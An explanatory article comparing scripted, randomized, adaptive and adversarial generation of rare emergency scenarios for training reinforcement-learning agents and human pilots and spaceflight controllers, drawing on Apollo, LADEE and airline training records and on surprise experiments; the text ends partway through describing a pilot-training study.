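# Scripted, randomized and adversarially generated rare events in training: what the evidence shows for people and learning agents

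## Four ways to practise rare events in a simulator

Pilots, spacecraft controllers and, more recently, computer programs that learn by trial and error practise emergencies in simulators because real ones are too rare to learn from and too expensive to stage. A simulator can produce far more emergencies than anyone has time to practise, so someone or something has to choose among them. A human expert can write the emergency in advance, or a computer can draw one at random. An algorithm can also match the emergency to what the trainee can almost handle, or search for one that makes the trainee fail.

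### One engine failure, four exercises

In *scripted failure injection*, a human designer decides beforehand which fault occurs and when. A flight instructor, for example, may plan to cut the left engine just as the aircraft leaves the runway. In spaceflight, the simulation supervisor, or SimSup, plans the faults. *SimSup's Loop* (Owens and Crocker, 2015) describes a script from the rehearsals for LADEE, a NASA lunar orbiter. Several minutes before the engine burn that would put the craft into lunar orbit, the SimSup introduced an electrical fault that switched off the unit operating the thruster valves. The controllers had to clear the fault or miss the burn. Most of the difficulty lies in the timing, and a randomly timed fault would rarely fall within those few minutes.

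In *domain randomization*, engineers fix a range of settings, and a computer randomly draws a new scenario from that range for every attempt, whatever the trainee can already do. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) describes a simple version for a robot that moves on eight small thrusters. Each thruster delivers a thrust of s × u + δ, where u is the command it receives. A healthy thruster has s = 1 and δ = 0. At the start of each attempt, the computer picks how many thrusters fail, possibly none, and how they fail. A weakened thruster gets a random s between 0 and 1, a dead one gets s = 0, and one jammed open keeps s = 1 but adds a random constant push δ.

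Dennis, Jaques and colleagues coined the name *unsupervised environment design* (UED) in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Their definition includes random draws, but the term is more useful in a narrower sense, where an algorithm chooses the settings according to the trainee's current performance. A beginner might get a mild loss of thrust high above the ground, then a larger loss nearer the ground once the mild one is easy. To find scenarios just beyond the trainee's current ability, their method, PAIRED, trains a second learner alongside the first and rewards the scenario builder when the second succeeds where the first fails. The gap between their scores estimates *regret*, the best score achievable in a scenario minus the trainee's score. The builder therefore gets no reward for an engine failure that nobody could survive.

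*Adversarial scenario generation* searches for a loss of thrust that would make a particular pilot, human or not, crash. This might be a modest loss that coincides with a gust just before touchdown. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that failures are almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for any driver to react. Finding just any failure is therefore usually uninformative, so their algorithm looks for the most probable chain of events that ends in one. They ran it on prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and engineers test automated cars with similar searches that change how other road users behave.

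Scripted failures come from the training of aircrew and spaceflight controllers. Domain randomization comes from robotics, and Dennis and colleagues trace it to Nick Jakobi's 1997 work on evolving robot controllers in noisy simulators. Unsupervised environment design (UED) grew out of research on automatic curricula and on decisions under ignorance. Adversarial generation grew out of aviation safety testing and robust control, which prepares a controller for the worst disturbance.

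The methods are easy to combine, and even plain randomization is partly scripted, since a person chooses the range. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) had people label moments of simulated motorway driving as dangerous or safe, trained a classifier on the labels, and used it to guide an adversarial search. In one of their two set-ups, the median share of unsafe moments in the crashes found was 32%, compared with 21% for a search guided by the distance to the car ahead.

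### What a learning program needs from a simulator

In machine learning the trainee is an *agent*, a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, for choosing an action based on what it observes. A *simulator* is a program that computes how a system would behave. The main reason for using one is that real measurements can be costly, slow and hazardous to collect (Liu and David, 2026, *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*). As the agent acts, it receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well it is doing. Learning by trial and error from these scores is *reinforcement learning*. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to success, a crash or the time limit. The *scenario settings* are the values that must be chosen before an episode can run, such as which engine fails, when, and how much thrust remains. A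 complete set of them is a *scenario*, or a *level* in game-like worlds.

*MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines these elements to train an agent that flies a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, through a series of waypoints while one rotor delivers less than its full thrust. The agent observes the drone's velocity, its orientation and the relative positions of the next two waypoints, but it cannot directly observe that a rotor is weak. Its actions set the throttle and the drone's rates of rotation. The reward grows with progress towards the next waypoint and shrinks slightly with jerky control. Leaving the permitted space brings a large penalty and ends the episode.

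An untrained policy acts mostly at random, and training shifts it towards actions that turned out better than expected. It can learn to manage a weak rotor only from flights with a weak rotor, or something close to one. It needs many of these flights, some with worse scores than others, because training uses the differences to identify which actions helped. For thrust loss, Zhou and colleagues needed 7.37 billion steps of a hundredth of a second each, or about 2.3 years of continuous flight. A single workstation completed this in 53 minutes by simulating tens of thousands of quadrotors at once. A policy trained only on a healthy quadrotor completed 69% of the test courses when one rotor had lost 30% of its thrust, and 11% when it had lost 45%. A policy trained with domain randomization over losses of 0 to 50% completed more than 96% in both cases.

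A simulator that reproduced rare events at their real frequency would supply them too slowly. If an engine failed once in 100,000 flights, the agent would go through about 100,000 uneventful episodes for each useful one. In *Adaptive Guidance and Integrated Navigation with Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2019) trained a simulated Mars lander with reduced thrust in half of all episodes, though they noted that a real engine "would hopefully be more reliable".

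Practising emergencies in real aircraft has proved deadly. *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (1998), a study by the American and European aerospace industry associations (AIA/AECMA), counted about three accidents a year worldwide in which a crew in commercial service mishandled an engine malfunction that should have been harmless. Training flights that simulated an engine failure added about two more a year, though nobody can count the accidents that such training prevented. Engines had become so reliable that many pilots would never experience a genuine failure in service, so training was their only chance to practise for one.

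Instructors in light aircraft often have no suitable simulator, so they run emergency drills in the air. *Training for emergencies*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), explains that making a drill more realistic reduces the safety margin and so makes a real emergency more likely. According to *A Review of Training Procedures for Simulated Engine Failure after Take-Off Exercises* (2024), two-thirds of the Australian accidents in these exercises at or below 400 feet were fatal.

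### Coverage, realism and artifact exploitation

Whether simulated practice helps in a real emergency depends heavily on what the scenarios contain. *Coverage* is how much of what can go wrong in use also appears in the practice or test scenarios. One way to measure it is to check the scenarios against a list. Owens and Crocker, for example, treat a spacecraft operator as part of a control loop that includes commands, a controller, actuators such as thrusters, sensors, and outside disturbances, and choose scenarios so that trainees meet trouble in each part of the loop. Another way is to compare the scenarios with accident records. AIA/AECMA examined 79 accidents and incidents on turbofan aircraft in which crews had mishandled a malfunction, and found that 63% began with a compressor surge, a violent breakdown of the airflow inside the engine. But pilot training at the time concentrated on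 a clean, abrupt loss of thrust.

A learning agent can also be tested directly on conditions outside its training range. When Zhou and colleagues cut one rotor's thrust by 60%, the policy that had trained on random losses of up to 50% succeeded on only 31% of courses. Another policy, which could infer the fault from its recent flight history, still succeeded on over 70%, so a gap in the training scenarios does not necessarily make a policy fail. None of these measures covers a fault that nobody has thought of and that appears in no record.

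*Realism* is how closely a scenario matches what could occur in use. A scenario can be realistic in how the emergency behaves but not in how often it happens, or the reverse. The natural way to measure realistic behaviour is to compare the simulation with recordings from the real system. In the 1990s, aviation regulators would normally qualify a flight simulator only against the aircraft manufacturer's flight-test data. There was no such standard for engine malfunctions, and AIA/AECMA found that simulator builders had often based them on the recollections of the few pilots who had experienced one. A surge at high power sounds like a shotgun fired ten feet away and can shake the whole airframe, but pilots reported that simulated surges were far too mild. Liu and David call the same problem for learning agents the *reality gap*, and list friction, air resistance and sensor delays among the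 things that simulators tend to simplify.

The frequency of a simulated event needs to be compared with operating records. Instructors in light twin-engine aircraft have typically staged the engine failure below 400 feet above the ground. *A Review of Training Procedures for Simulated Engine Failure after Take-Off Exercises* notes that real failures in twin-engine aircraft in Australian records occurred at an average of 1,500 feet above sea level. The two figures use different baselines, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the drill seems to take place lower than the typical failure. This may be reasonable, because a failure close to the ground leaves the least time to react, and there is a case for practising the worst moment more often than it occurs. The Mars lander similarly had a failing engine in every second episode.

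*Artifact exploitation* means succeeding by using a feature of the scenario or simulator that is absent in real use. People do this as well as learning agents. In turboprop training flights, the instructor imitates an engine failure by pulling back a power lever, and AIA/AECMA observed that this movement was the trainee's main cue, while the instruments still showed a healthy engine at low power. A pilot can pass many such drills without having to work out from the instruments which engine has failed, but in a real failure nobody moves the lever. The industry calls practice that instils behaviour unsuited to real flight *negative training*.

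Researchers can measure how much a policy depends on a simulator artifact by removing the artifact and testing the policy again. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports an accidental test of this kind. After successful flights with a real aircraft, the team discovered that a bug had made turning about twice as hard in their simulator as it should have been. When they corrected the bug without changing the policy, its simulated performance fell slightly, so the policy had adapted to the error but did not depend on it. A bug that made the task easier could have hidden the fact that a policy had no real skill. The method works only if someone finds the artifact first.

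### Training and testing

A scenario can be used to train a policy, with the outcome of each episode changing it, or to test a fixed policy. Tests preferably use scenarios that the agent has not met before. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the usual arrangement. The policies were trained with control surfaces stuck in one position, then tested in 1,000 episodes in which a surface stuck at a random moment, sometimes at an angle between those used in training. A further set of tests used a fault absent from training, a surface that flutters for one to ten seconds.

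A scenario that works well as a test can be useless for training. Dennis and colleagues let an adversary apply forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and raised the limit on those forces from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, an adversary rewarded only for lowering the robot's score could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward dropped to zero and stayed there. This result would help a designer find a force that the robot cannot withstand, but it is almost useless for training, because when every attempt scores zero, no action looks better than any other. PAIRED's adversary, which was not rewarded for impossible tasks, kept the forces within what the robot could learn to handle.

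Scenarios that are good for training can mislead when used as tests, particularly if one looks only at averages. Gaudet and colleagues tested each of their Mars-landing policies over 10,000 episodes. A policy without memory and one that could draw on the previous 20 steps both touched down at about 1 metre per second on average, well below the limit of 2. The worst landing was at 1.15 metres per second with memory and 4.76 without it, which was fast enough to count as a failure. Engines in the simulation also failed far more often than any space agency would accept, so a mission planner who wanted the odds of losing the lander would have to weight these results by the failure rate of real engines.

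## What the records of spaceflight and airline rehearsals show

In September 1959, twenty months before the first American flew in space, NASA formed a small group to train the people who would control its flights from the ground. The group had to work out how to stage an emergency for a whole control room. Harold Miller, one of its first members, described the work in his memoir, *The Early Days of Simulation and Operations* (2013). Accounts by people who ran or went through the rehearsals are good evidence of what happened and what changed afterwards, but they cannot show that other rehearsals would have worked less well, because nobody compared them.

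### How a simulation supervisor works

In rehearsals for Project Mercury, NASA's first crewed programme, an astronaut lay in a cockpit trainer while controllers sat at their real consoles. The trainer sent data in the same form as the real capsule, so the controllers first had to decide, as in flight, whether an odd reading came from a failing spacecraft or a failing instrument. The flight path was less convincing because technicians recorded it on tape beforehand, and the simulation staff had to guess when the controllers would call off a launch. If the controllers called it off earlier than the staff had guessed, the displays showed the rocket still flying. From the Gemini programme onwards, an abort changed the simulated flight path, so controllers could see the consequences of their decisions.

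The first scenarios were single sheets of paper, sometimes with scribbled notes. Miller, the SimSup for Mercury-Atlas 7, and his colleague Richard Koos produced the first documented set for that mission, which flew in May 1962. Scenarios could involve people as well as hardware faults. A SimSup could tell a controller that he was having a heart attack, and the flight director then had to manage without him.

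The group allowed any failure, however improbable, as long as there was a way out of it. It never staged a serious medical emergency in orbit, for example, because the controllers could not have solved it. This rule kept unsolvable scenarios out of training, as PAIRED's reward is meant to do automatically. The SimSup gave no grades, and the flight director decided whether the team was ready. But controllers knew they could lose their place if they performed badly, and some told Miller that real missions were less stressful than the simulations.

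Some scenarios targeted a particular mistake. Miller's staff gave every new flight dynamics officer, the controller responsible for the trajectory, a launch into an orbit whose lowest point was too close to the Earth. A burn raises the opposite side of the orbit, so the right response is to wait until the spacecraft reaches its highest point and fire the engine there. The natural reaction is to fire at once. The first officer to face this scenario ordered an immediate burn, which only raised the highest point.

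Miller's freedom to invent failures led to conflict with the Marshall Space Flight Center, which built the Saturn rockets. Marshall wanted him to take faults from its failure analysis, a systematic list of the ways each part could fail. Miller thought this far too restrictive, because engineers would fix any failure they considered likely, after which it would no longer be realistic. He chose failures based on the procedures and conversations they would force the team to go through. One was the loss of two engines on the Saturn's second stage, which Marshall insisted could never happen. The next mission lost two second-stage engines because a shutdown signal had been wired to a healthy engine.

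Miller tells several stories like this. Controllers scoffed at a scenario in which their whole control centre at Cape Canaveral went dead, until a bulldozer cut its power cables a few weeks before a crewed flight. In another case, a leak was rehearsed in the pressure tank of an Agena, an uncrewed target vehicle, and on the next mission a real leak produced an almost identical pressure curve. But Miller does not say how many rehearsed failures never occurred, and did not know whether the simulation records had survived. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the SimSups predicted failures well or rehearsed so many that some were bound to happen.

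Rehearsing the right event did not guarantee a rehearsed response either. Before John Glenn's orbital flight in 1962, controllers practised for a loose heat shield, though without Glenn. When a signal during the flight suggested that the shield was loose, they reacted quite differently from the way they had in practice. The flight director spent two orbits asking the spacecraft's manufacturer for a recommendation that never came, then made the decision on his own team's advice.

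By the time of the Moon landings, landing crews spent slightly more than half of their training time in simulators. Woodling, Faber and colleagues (1973), in *Apollo Experience Report*, counted almost 30,000 hours of simulator training for Apollo up to its fifteenth mission, compared with 1,330 for all of Mercury. One reason they give is that a test pilot can approach the limits of a new aircraft gradually, over many flights, whereas an astronaut is committed to the entire mission at lift-off.

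### The alarm rehearsed before Apollo 11

Eugene Kranz, the flight director for the first Moon landing, said in an interview that the simulation supervisor (SimSup) sat in on planning meetings to find material for scenarios (*Oral History 2 Transcript*, 1999). The SimSup wrote down where Kranz and the astronauts could not agree, which questions they had settled only because it was late, and which people did not get on. He also read the mission rules, which set out in advance what to do if something failed. If his team doubted a rule, he wrote a scenario to test whether the controllers would stick to it. These scenarios were scripted, but the SimSup chose them according to the trainees' weaknesses, much as an adaptive algorithm would.

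The rules mattered because there was often no time to think. Larry Keyser, who coordinated them, reported that they provided prompt, preplanned action for 80% of in-flight failures during Apollo. NASA planned to evaluate them extensively in the coming simulations, according to the preface to its *Apollo Flight Mission Rules* (1969) for Apollo 11, dated three months before the launch.

Kranz's team found its first landing rehearsals easy. Koos, by then the simulation supervisor, decided that the controllers were overconfident and made the descent harder. Close to the Moon's surface was a zone in which the lander would hit the ground whatever the crew did. The limits of this zone depended on altitude and speed, and the controllers' information was about three seconds old. For a couple of weeks, the controllers either waited too long and crashed or aborted when they could have landed. Kranz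 recalled that the astronauts and the controllers no longer wanted to train with each other.

The last rehearsals before a launch were supposed to build confidence. *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, by the historian Matthew Hersch, reports that on the afternoon of 5 July 1969, eleven days before launch, Koos triggered alarm 1201 in the lander's computer, which the team had never studied. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, called for an abort, and Kranz went into the debriefing believing that they had done everything right. Koos told them that they should have checked whether guidance, navigation and the thrusters were still working, and aborted only if something else was wrong. Bales began studying the alarms that evening and phoned Kranz late at night to say that Koos had been right.

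In response to the aborted simulation, Kranz ordered a full set of rules for computer alarms, and the team spent another four hours the next day rehearsing different alarms. Jack Garman, a young computer specialist who supported Bales, kept a handwritten list of the alarms under the plexiglass of his console during the landing. In *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing*, Garman described the list as the official result of the study that followed the simulation.

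On 20 July, as Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin descended, the computer raised alarm 1202 and later 1201. Peter Adler, who helped program the lander's software, explained both in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998). The computer assigned each job a small block of temporary memory, and some jobs a larger one as well. Alarm 1202 meant that no small block was free, and 1201 that no large one was. Each time, the computer restarted, resumed steering and running the crew's display, and dropped the surplus jobs. The surplus came from a fault in the connection to a radar, which took up about 13% of the computer's time and caused five alarms in all, according to Don Eyles's *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004). Bales and Garman recognised the alarms immediately, and the landing went ahead.

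This is about as close to a before-and-after comparison as the spaceflight records come. The same officer faced the same kind of alarm twice within about two weeks, and aborted the first time but not the second. The rehearsal showed the controllers that they had no rule for the alarm while there was still time to write one, but it did not supply the answer by itself. Adler attributes the controllers' confidence to programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had tested the restart extensively. Hersch notes that the simulations had never fully tested the radar arrangement behind the real alarms. Practising the symptom was still enough, because the right response was the same whatever had overloaded the computer.

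The choice of fault may have depended on one person's knowledge. According to *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms, Dies*, Garman recalled helping the trainers and had a part in triggering the alarm that led Bales to abort. The accounts differ on other details. Hersch puts two astronauts from a later crew in the simulator that day, while Kranz's account suggests that it was the Apollo 11 crew. Miller names Jay Honeycutt rather than Koos as the SimSup. But Kranz, Hersch and Garman agree that the failed rehearsal led to further work on the alarms.

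Rehearsals could expose faults in the spacecraft's design as well as in the team. In the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *Simulation and Training* (2001), Margaret Hamilton, who worked on the Apollo software, recalled a session with astronauts that ended with the simulated vehicle crashing. She said the programmers had to take steps to prevent the same crash on a real mission, and might not have found the problem without the rehearsal.

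### Deriving scenarios from a control loop

More than four decades later, Brandon Owens was the SimSup for LADEE, the lunar orbiter whose thruster-valve fault served as an example of a scripted failure. Owens and Crocker call the usual way of designing rehearsals the Procedure Model, in which the designer takes a written procedure and creates a situation that requires it. This gives trainees practice with their main tools, but it covers the possible emergencies only if the procedures do and there is time to rehearse every branch of them. Some expensive human spaceflight programmes arguably came close, with hundreds of procedures and hundreds of hours of practice, but LADEE was a small mission with only a few rehearsals in which to use any faults.

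Their alternative is meant to disrupt every part of the control loop. It starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system can reach a dangerous condition. The job of LADEE's guidance operator, who was responsible for where the spacecraft pointed, illustrates the method's eight steps.

1. Name the losses that matter, without saying what would cause them. One of LADEE's was a failure to collect its scientific data.
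2. Describe the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that can lead to a loss. In this case, the mission is unable to collect data.
3. Turn each hazard into a constraint on the mission. LADEE must be able to take measurements at the required times.
4. Translate this into constraints on one operator. The guidance operator must keep the spacecraft pointing in an acceptable direction while the instruments are collecting data.
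5. List the quantities that show whether the operator is meeting the constraint. Here they are the spacecraft's orientation, how fast it is turning, and how quickly that speed is changing.
6. Identify the control loop that governs these quantities. LADEE's software estimated the orientation from a star tracker and other sensors. It then turned the spacecraft with four thrusters and four reaction wheels, which are flywheels that rotate a craft by changing speed.
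7. Ask how control could fail. A necessary command may be missing, a command may be harmful, it may come at the wrong time, or it may last too long or not long enough. Then look for causes around the loop. A mistake in the software, for example, could send a harmful command to a wheel.
8. Choose scenarios that, between them, disrupt every part of the loop.

The last step is necessary because the analysis produces far more cases than an operator could rehearse in a career. Owens and Crocker assume that faults in the same part of different loops resemble each other. If so, an operator who has dealt with a software fault in one loop is better prepared for a software fault in another, and a small set of scenarios can cover a large range of emergencies. Even this small set was too much for each LADEE operator to go through, so Owens spread the scenarios across the team.

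### What went wrong on LADEE

Owens and Crocker list 24 kinds of trouble they rehearsed and 15 that occurred in flight, sorted by the part of the loop where they arose. The table gives examples of each.

| Part of the loop | Rehearsed | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from the ground | A controller "accidentally" sends the command for safe mode, a protective state that interrupts the science; workstations fail | Faulty instruction files make ground stations miss the start of some contacts |
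| Controller | A sign error in the control software for one reaction wheel | Software switches off all four reaction wheels on launch day |
| Actuators | A short circuit stops a reaction wheel; one wheel has too much friction | No significant problem |
| Inputs to the spacecraft and its operators | Corrupted tracking data; unavailable ground stations | Corrupted tracking data; unavailable ground stations |
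| Outside disturbances | Radiation causes memory errors and a reboot | Radiation causes memory errors; another lunar orbiter threatens to come too close |
| The spacecraft and its radio link | Damaged solar cells; a drifting radio oscillator | Signals reflected off the Moon interfere with commands |
| Sensors | The star tracker switches itself off; a wheel's speed sensor gives biased readings | The star tracker gives false readings, which force the spacecraft into safe mode |

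The most important similarity between the rehearsal and the real launch was a fault in the software controlling the reaction wheels. In the rehearsal, Owens reversed a sign in the software for one wheel. After the simulated launch, that wheel ran up to its top speed and drove the other three to theirs, and the spacecraft could no longer control its orientation. On the real launch day, the software misclassified normal wheel behaviour as a fault and turned off all four wheels. The mechanisms were almost opposite, but the operators faced a similar puzzle because the wheels themselves were healthy in both cases. Nobody had identified the real problem in advance or written a procedure for it. The team solved it within hours, which Owens and Crocker believe may have saved the mission.

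In another match between rehearsal and flight, the causes also differed. Owens had made the simulated Moon reflect and radiate more heat than the operators expected. In flight, some components overheated after the spacecraft reached lunar orbit, but because the earlier calculations had left out some of its orientations and how long its transmitter would be on.

Owens began a couple of simulations with damaged solar cells. The spacecraft had power to spare and hardly used those cells, so the damage left almost no trace in the data. That made the exercise useful, because the power operators went on to develop new tools for finding such damage. Owens also planned a scenario about the other lunar orbiter, but abandoned it when something else went wrong during the simulation.

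Before launch, the team had written 29 contingency procedures for sensor and actuator failures. Training based only on these procedures would therefore have left out most of the loop. In flight, no actuator failed and only a few sensors had problems, while many problems arose in parts of the loop that the procedures generally ignored. Owens and Crocker regard this as evidence for their method. It is fair evidence that the procedures had gaps, but it does not show that the attention to actuators was wasted. Actuators often fail on other missions, and Owens and Crocker themselves attribute LADEE's good fortune partly to its short duration.

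The case for the training itself is weaker. There was one mission and no comparison group, so nobody knows how long a team trained only on procedures would have taken to recover the wheels. The team had also done many other exercises, in which it practiced planned activities without deliberate faults. The people who wrote the rehearsals also judged which ones resembled flight problems, and with categories as broad as "controller" and "sensor", some resemblance was likely whatever happened. Owens and Crocker acknowledge that a statistical test is unlikely because spacecraft teams train too rarely and their missions differ too much. They leave open how to divide a small number of rehearsals between their method and the Procedure Model.

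### Trainees who know what is coming

A scripted emergency loses much of its value once the trainee knows the script. In written comments from a symposium on emergency training, published by NASA's Ames Research Center, an anonymous participant described a book that each class of newly hired pilots at one airline passed to the next. It named the examiners and listed what each of them asked or staged in the simulator, and the company and the training centre knew about it. Another participant wrote that crews lose training when they get "gouge", pilots' slang for inside information about a test. These comments show how the practice worked, but not how common it was. Using an examiner's habits to pass is a simple form of artifact exploitation, which also occurs in learning agents.

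Pilots could often guess the script without a book. Ben Berman, who was studying airline training, told a panel at the same symposium that the scenarios in line-oriented flight training, in which a crew flies a complete simulated trip, were "strictly predetermined". In a four-hour session, everyone knows that the flight will divert to another airport. Chris Reed, another panellist, said that most of the abnormal situations he saw in simulators amounted to seeing a warning light and carrying out its procedure. The pilots got little practice in noticing that something was wrong or working out what it was. Immanuel Barshi, the third panellist, said that research had found training to be aimed at the end-of-course test rather than at what pilots would remember later.

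Commercial pressure made this worse. Participants described sessions so full of required events that instructors had to keep repositioning the simulated aircraft to fit them all in. One called this training "for the event, not the situation". Some suggested remedies were simple, such as changing the scenarios often or letting instructors choose them.

Spacecraft controllers also look for hints about what the SimSup is planning. Owens and Crocker found some protection against this in "freebies", their term for unplanned problems such as an operator's mistake or a simulator fault. The SimSup can tell the trainees to ignore a freebie, restart the session, or let them treat it as real. Treating it as real may spoil the planned lesson, but a freebie often resembles something that could happen in flight. It also gives trainees who have guessed the script less reason to prepare only for the expected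 fault, because they still cannot be sure what will happen. This argument from experience is plausible, but Owens and Crocker offer no measurements and say their own attempts to use freebies had mixed success.

Some accidental faults in a simulator hinder training and are not worth keeping. In the first rehearsals of a Gemini rendezvous, the spacecraft was supposed to meet its target in the third orbit, but the simulation kept producing a meeting 24 orbits later. Miller's staff took three days to find the cause, a reversed sign in the launch direction. The controllers could not practise the rendezvous until the error was fixed, so the flight might have been delayed if the staff had not found it.

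### A simulator exercise that may have taught a harmful response

Predictable scenarios waste practice, and unrealistic ones can make a pilot worse. American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, took off from New York on 12 November 2001 and flew into the swirling air, or wake, left by a Boeing 747. The first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals hard to one side and then the other several times. Within seconds, the sideways loads tore off the tail fin. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

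The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its 2004 accident report that the first officer had not needed the rudder to control the aircraft. The contributing factors it named were the design of the A300-600's rudder system and parts of the airline's course on recovering from unusual positions. In one simulator exercise from the course, the instructor told the pilots they were following a large jet. The simulator then rolled the aircraft steeply and at first suppressed the effect of the pilot's controls, so the bank became severe before recovery could begin.

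The designers did this because a pilot who corrected the roll early would never have reached the steep bank that the exercise was about. But the exercise also taught pilots that a wake can throw an airliner onto its side, and that a moderate early correction does nothing. The NTSB found that the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what wakes do and led him to associate them with aggressive recoveries. It added that control movements learned this way could produce a very different and confusing response in a real aircraft. A simulator also has no real tail fin to break, so pilots who overused the rudder in the exercise would not have been penalized for it.

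Some evidence suggests that the lesson had carried over into his flying. A captain told investigators that the first officer had used the rudder aggressively in a wake on an earlier flight, in a Boeing 727, and had cited the course when challenged. The airline attributed the accident more to the Airbus's rudder pedals, which need only a small movement at high speed to produce a large effect. The NTSB accepted that this sensitivity played a part, and one accident is not enough to separate the effects of the pedals, the training and the pilot's own habits. The exercise is still a clear warning about scripted failures. A simulator is supposed to teach pilots how the aircraft responds to what they do, and the designers removed that connection to guarantee the planned emergency.

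### Evidence-based training

Airlines have since begun to change how they choose scenarios. Traditional recurrent training repeated a fixed list of manoeuvres, many of them based on accidents involving early jets. In 2007 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, started a project to base recurrent training on evidence from current operations. IATA's analysts used accident reports, flight recorder data, observations of crews on ordinary flights and training results. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, published a manual for the resulting method, *evidence-based training*, in 2013.

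The manual starts from the same difficulty as Owens and Crocker, that nobody can list every accident in advance. Modern aircraft are so reliable and complex that the next accident may well be one that no script contains. The method therefore uses scenarios mainly to develop general competencies, such as communication, decision-making and workload management. A session begins with a realistic flight in which the instructor looks for the crew's weaknesses. The pilots then practise manoeuvres that depend on handling skill, and spend the remaining time on varied scenarios, which the instructor can adapt to the weaknesses seen in the first flight. Like a SimSup, the instructor matches the emergency to the trainee, but within a framework that other instructors can follow.

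Regulators have allowed the change without requiring it. European Union rules adopted in December 2020 let an airline replace its traditional recurrent checks with a full evidence-based programme if its national authority approves. A mixed version, which keeps some of the old checks, was already available. In the United States, airlines can design training around their own data under the Advanced Qualification Program, a separate voluntary scheme dating from 1990.

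The word "evidence" in the name refers mainly to how the training topics are chosen. Data from thousands of flights can show which problems crews meet and which they handle badly, so it is a better basis for choosing topics than a list inherited from early jets. It is much harder to tell whether the new sessions prevent accidents. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that a single airline could fly for decades without being able to tell from its own record, and aircraft, procedures and air traffic control would all change in the meantime. Experiments on pilots can at least compare two kinds of practice directly.

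## Experiments on whether unpredictable practice helps pilots

Experimenters can measure how much surprise impairs a pilot by staging the same emergency twice, once when the pilot expects it and once when the pilot does not. Several teams have measured this impairment. To test whether a different kind of practice would reduce it, experimenters have to train two groups differently and then give both the same test. Most of the evidence on unpredictable practice comes from one small experiment.

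### Familiar emergencies at unexpected moments

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots for a paper published in 2013. They used three emergencies that airline pilots rehearse regularly: a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle; wind shear, a sudden change in the wind; and an engine failure. Each pilot faced these events both as training normally presents them and in unfamiliar circumstances.

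All 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions of the emergencies, according to a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors. Casner's team concluded that drills give pilots plenty of practice at responding to an emergency but very little at recognising one. That is plausible, but the unfamiliar versions may have been harder as well as less expected, and the team did not report how surprised the pilots were.

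*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) compared how pilots handled the same emergency with and without warning. Twenty airline pilots practised recoveries in a simulator and repeated the last stall until they could recover cleanly. Each then went through another stall twice, in which a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. One time, they knew it was coming. The other time, the researchers had led them to believe they were now in a study of spatial disorientation, and asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle just as the stall began. Half of the pilots had the surprise version first.

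The researchers checked four steps of the standard recovery, including the use of trim, an adjustment that helps to hold the nose down.

| Step in the recovery | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 pilots |
| Pushed the nose down before making other large corrections | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
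| Used the trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot completed more steps when surprised, and 14 completed fewer. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although pilots spent some of that time looking at the sickness scale. Everyone still recovered safely, losing an average of 1,693 feet in the surprise stall and 1,508 in the expected one. Many pilots missed steps even with a warning, so the practice had not made them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues could not rule out that thorough training would protect a pilot against surprise.

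Researchers distinguish surprise from startle, though pilots often experience both together. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) defines startle as a rapid bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang, and surprise as a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. Even the absence of an expected event can therefore cause surprise. The pilots in the stall experiment rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 and their startle at 4.3, and they were not significantly more anxious than in the expected stall. They probably struggled mainly because they misunderstood the situation. Landman described the remedy to Inside Science: "You adjust your idea of the world to what the world actually is."

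### Fourteen practice runs

If pilots have trouble working out what is happening, practice that makes them do so should help. Landman and several of the same colleagues tested this at Delft University of Technology. Van Oorschot (2017) first described the experiment in *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, and the team published a full analysis in 2018.

Twenty airline pilots, ten in each group, flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which was quite unlike the airliners they flew at work. Each pilot made 14 practice runs, totaling about 30 minutes of flying. Six were take-offs in which an engine failed. In the other eight, the pilot flew low along a runway and handled a jammed rudder in four runs and a failed engine in four.

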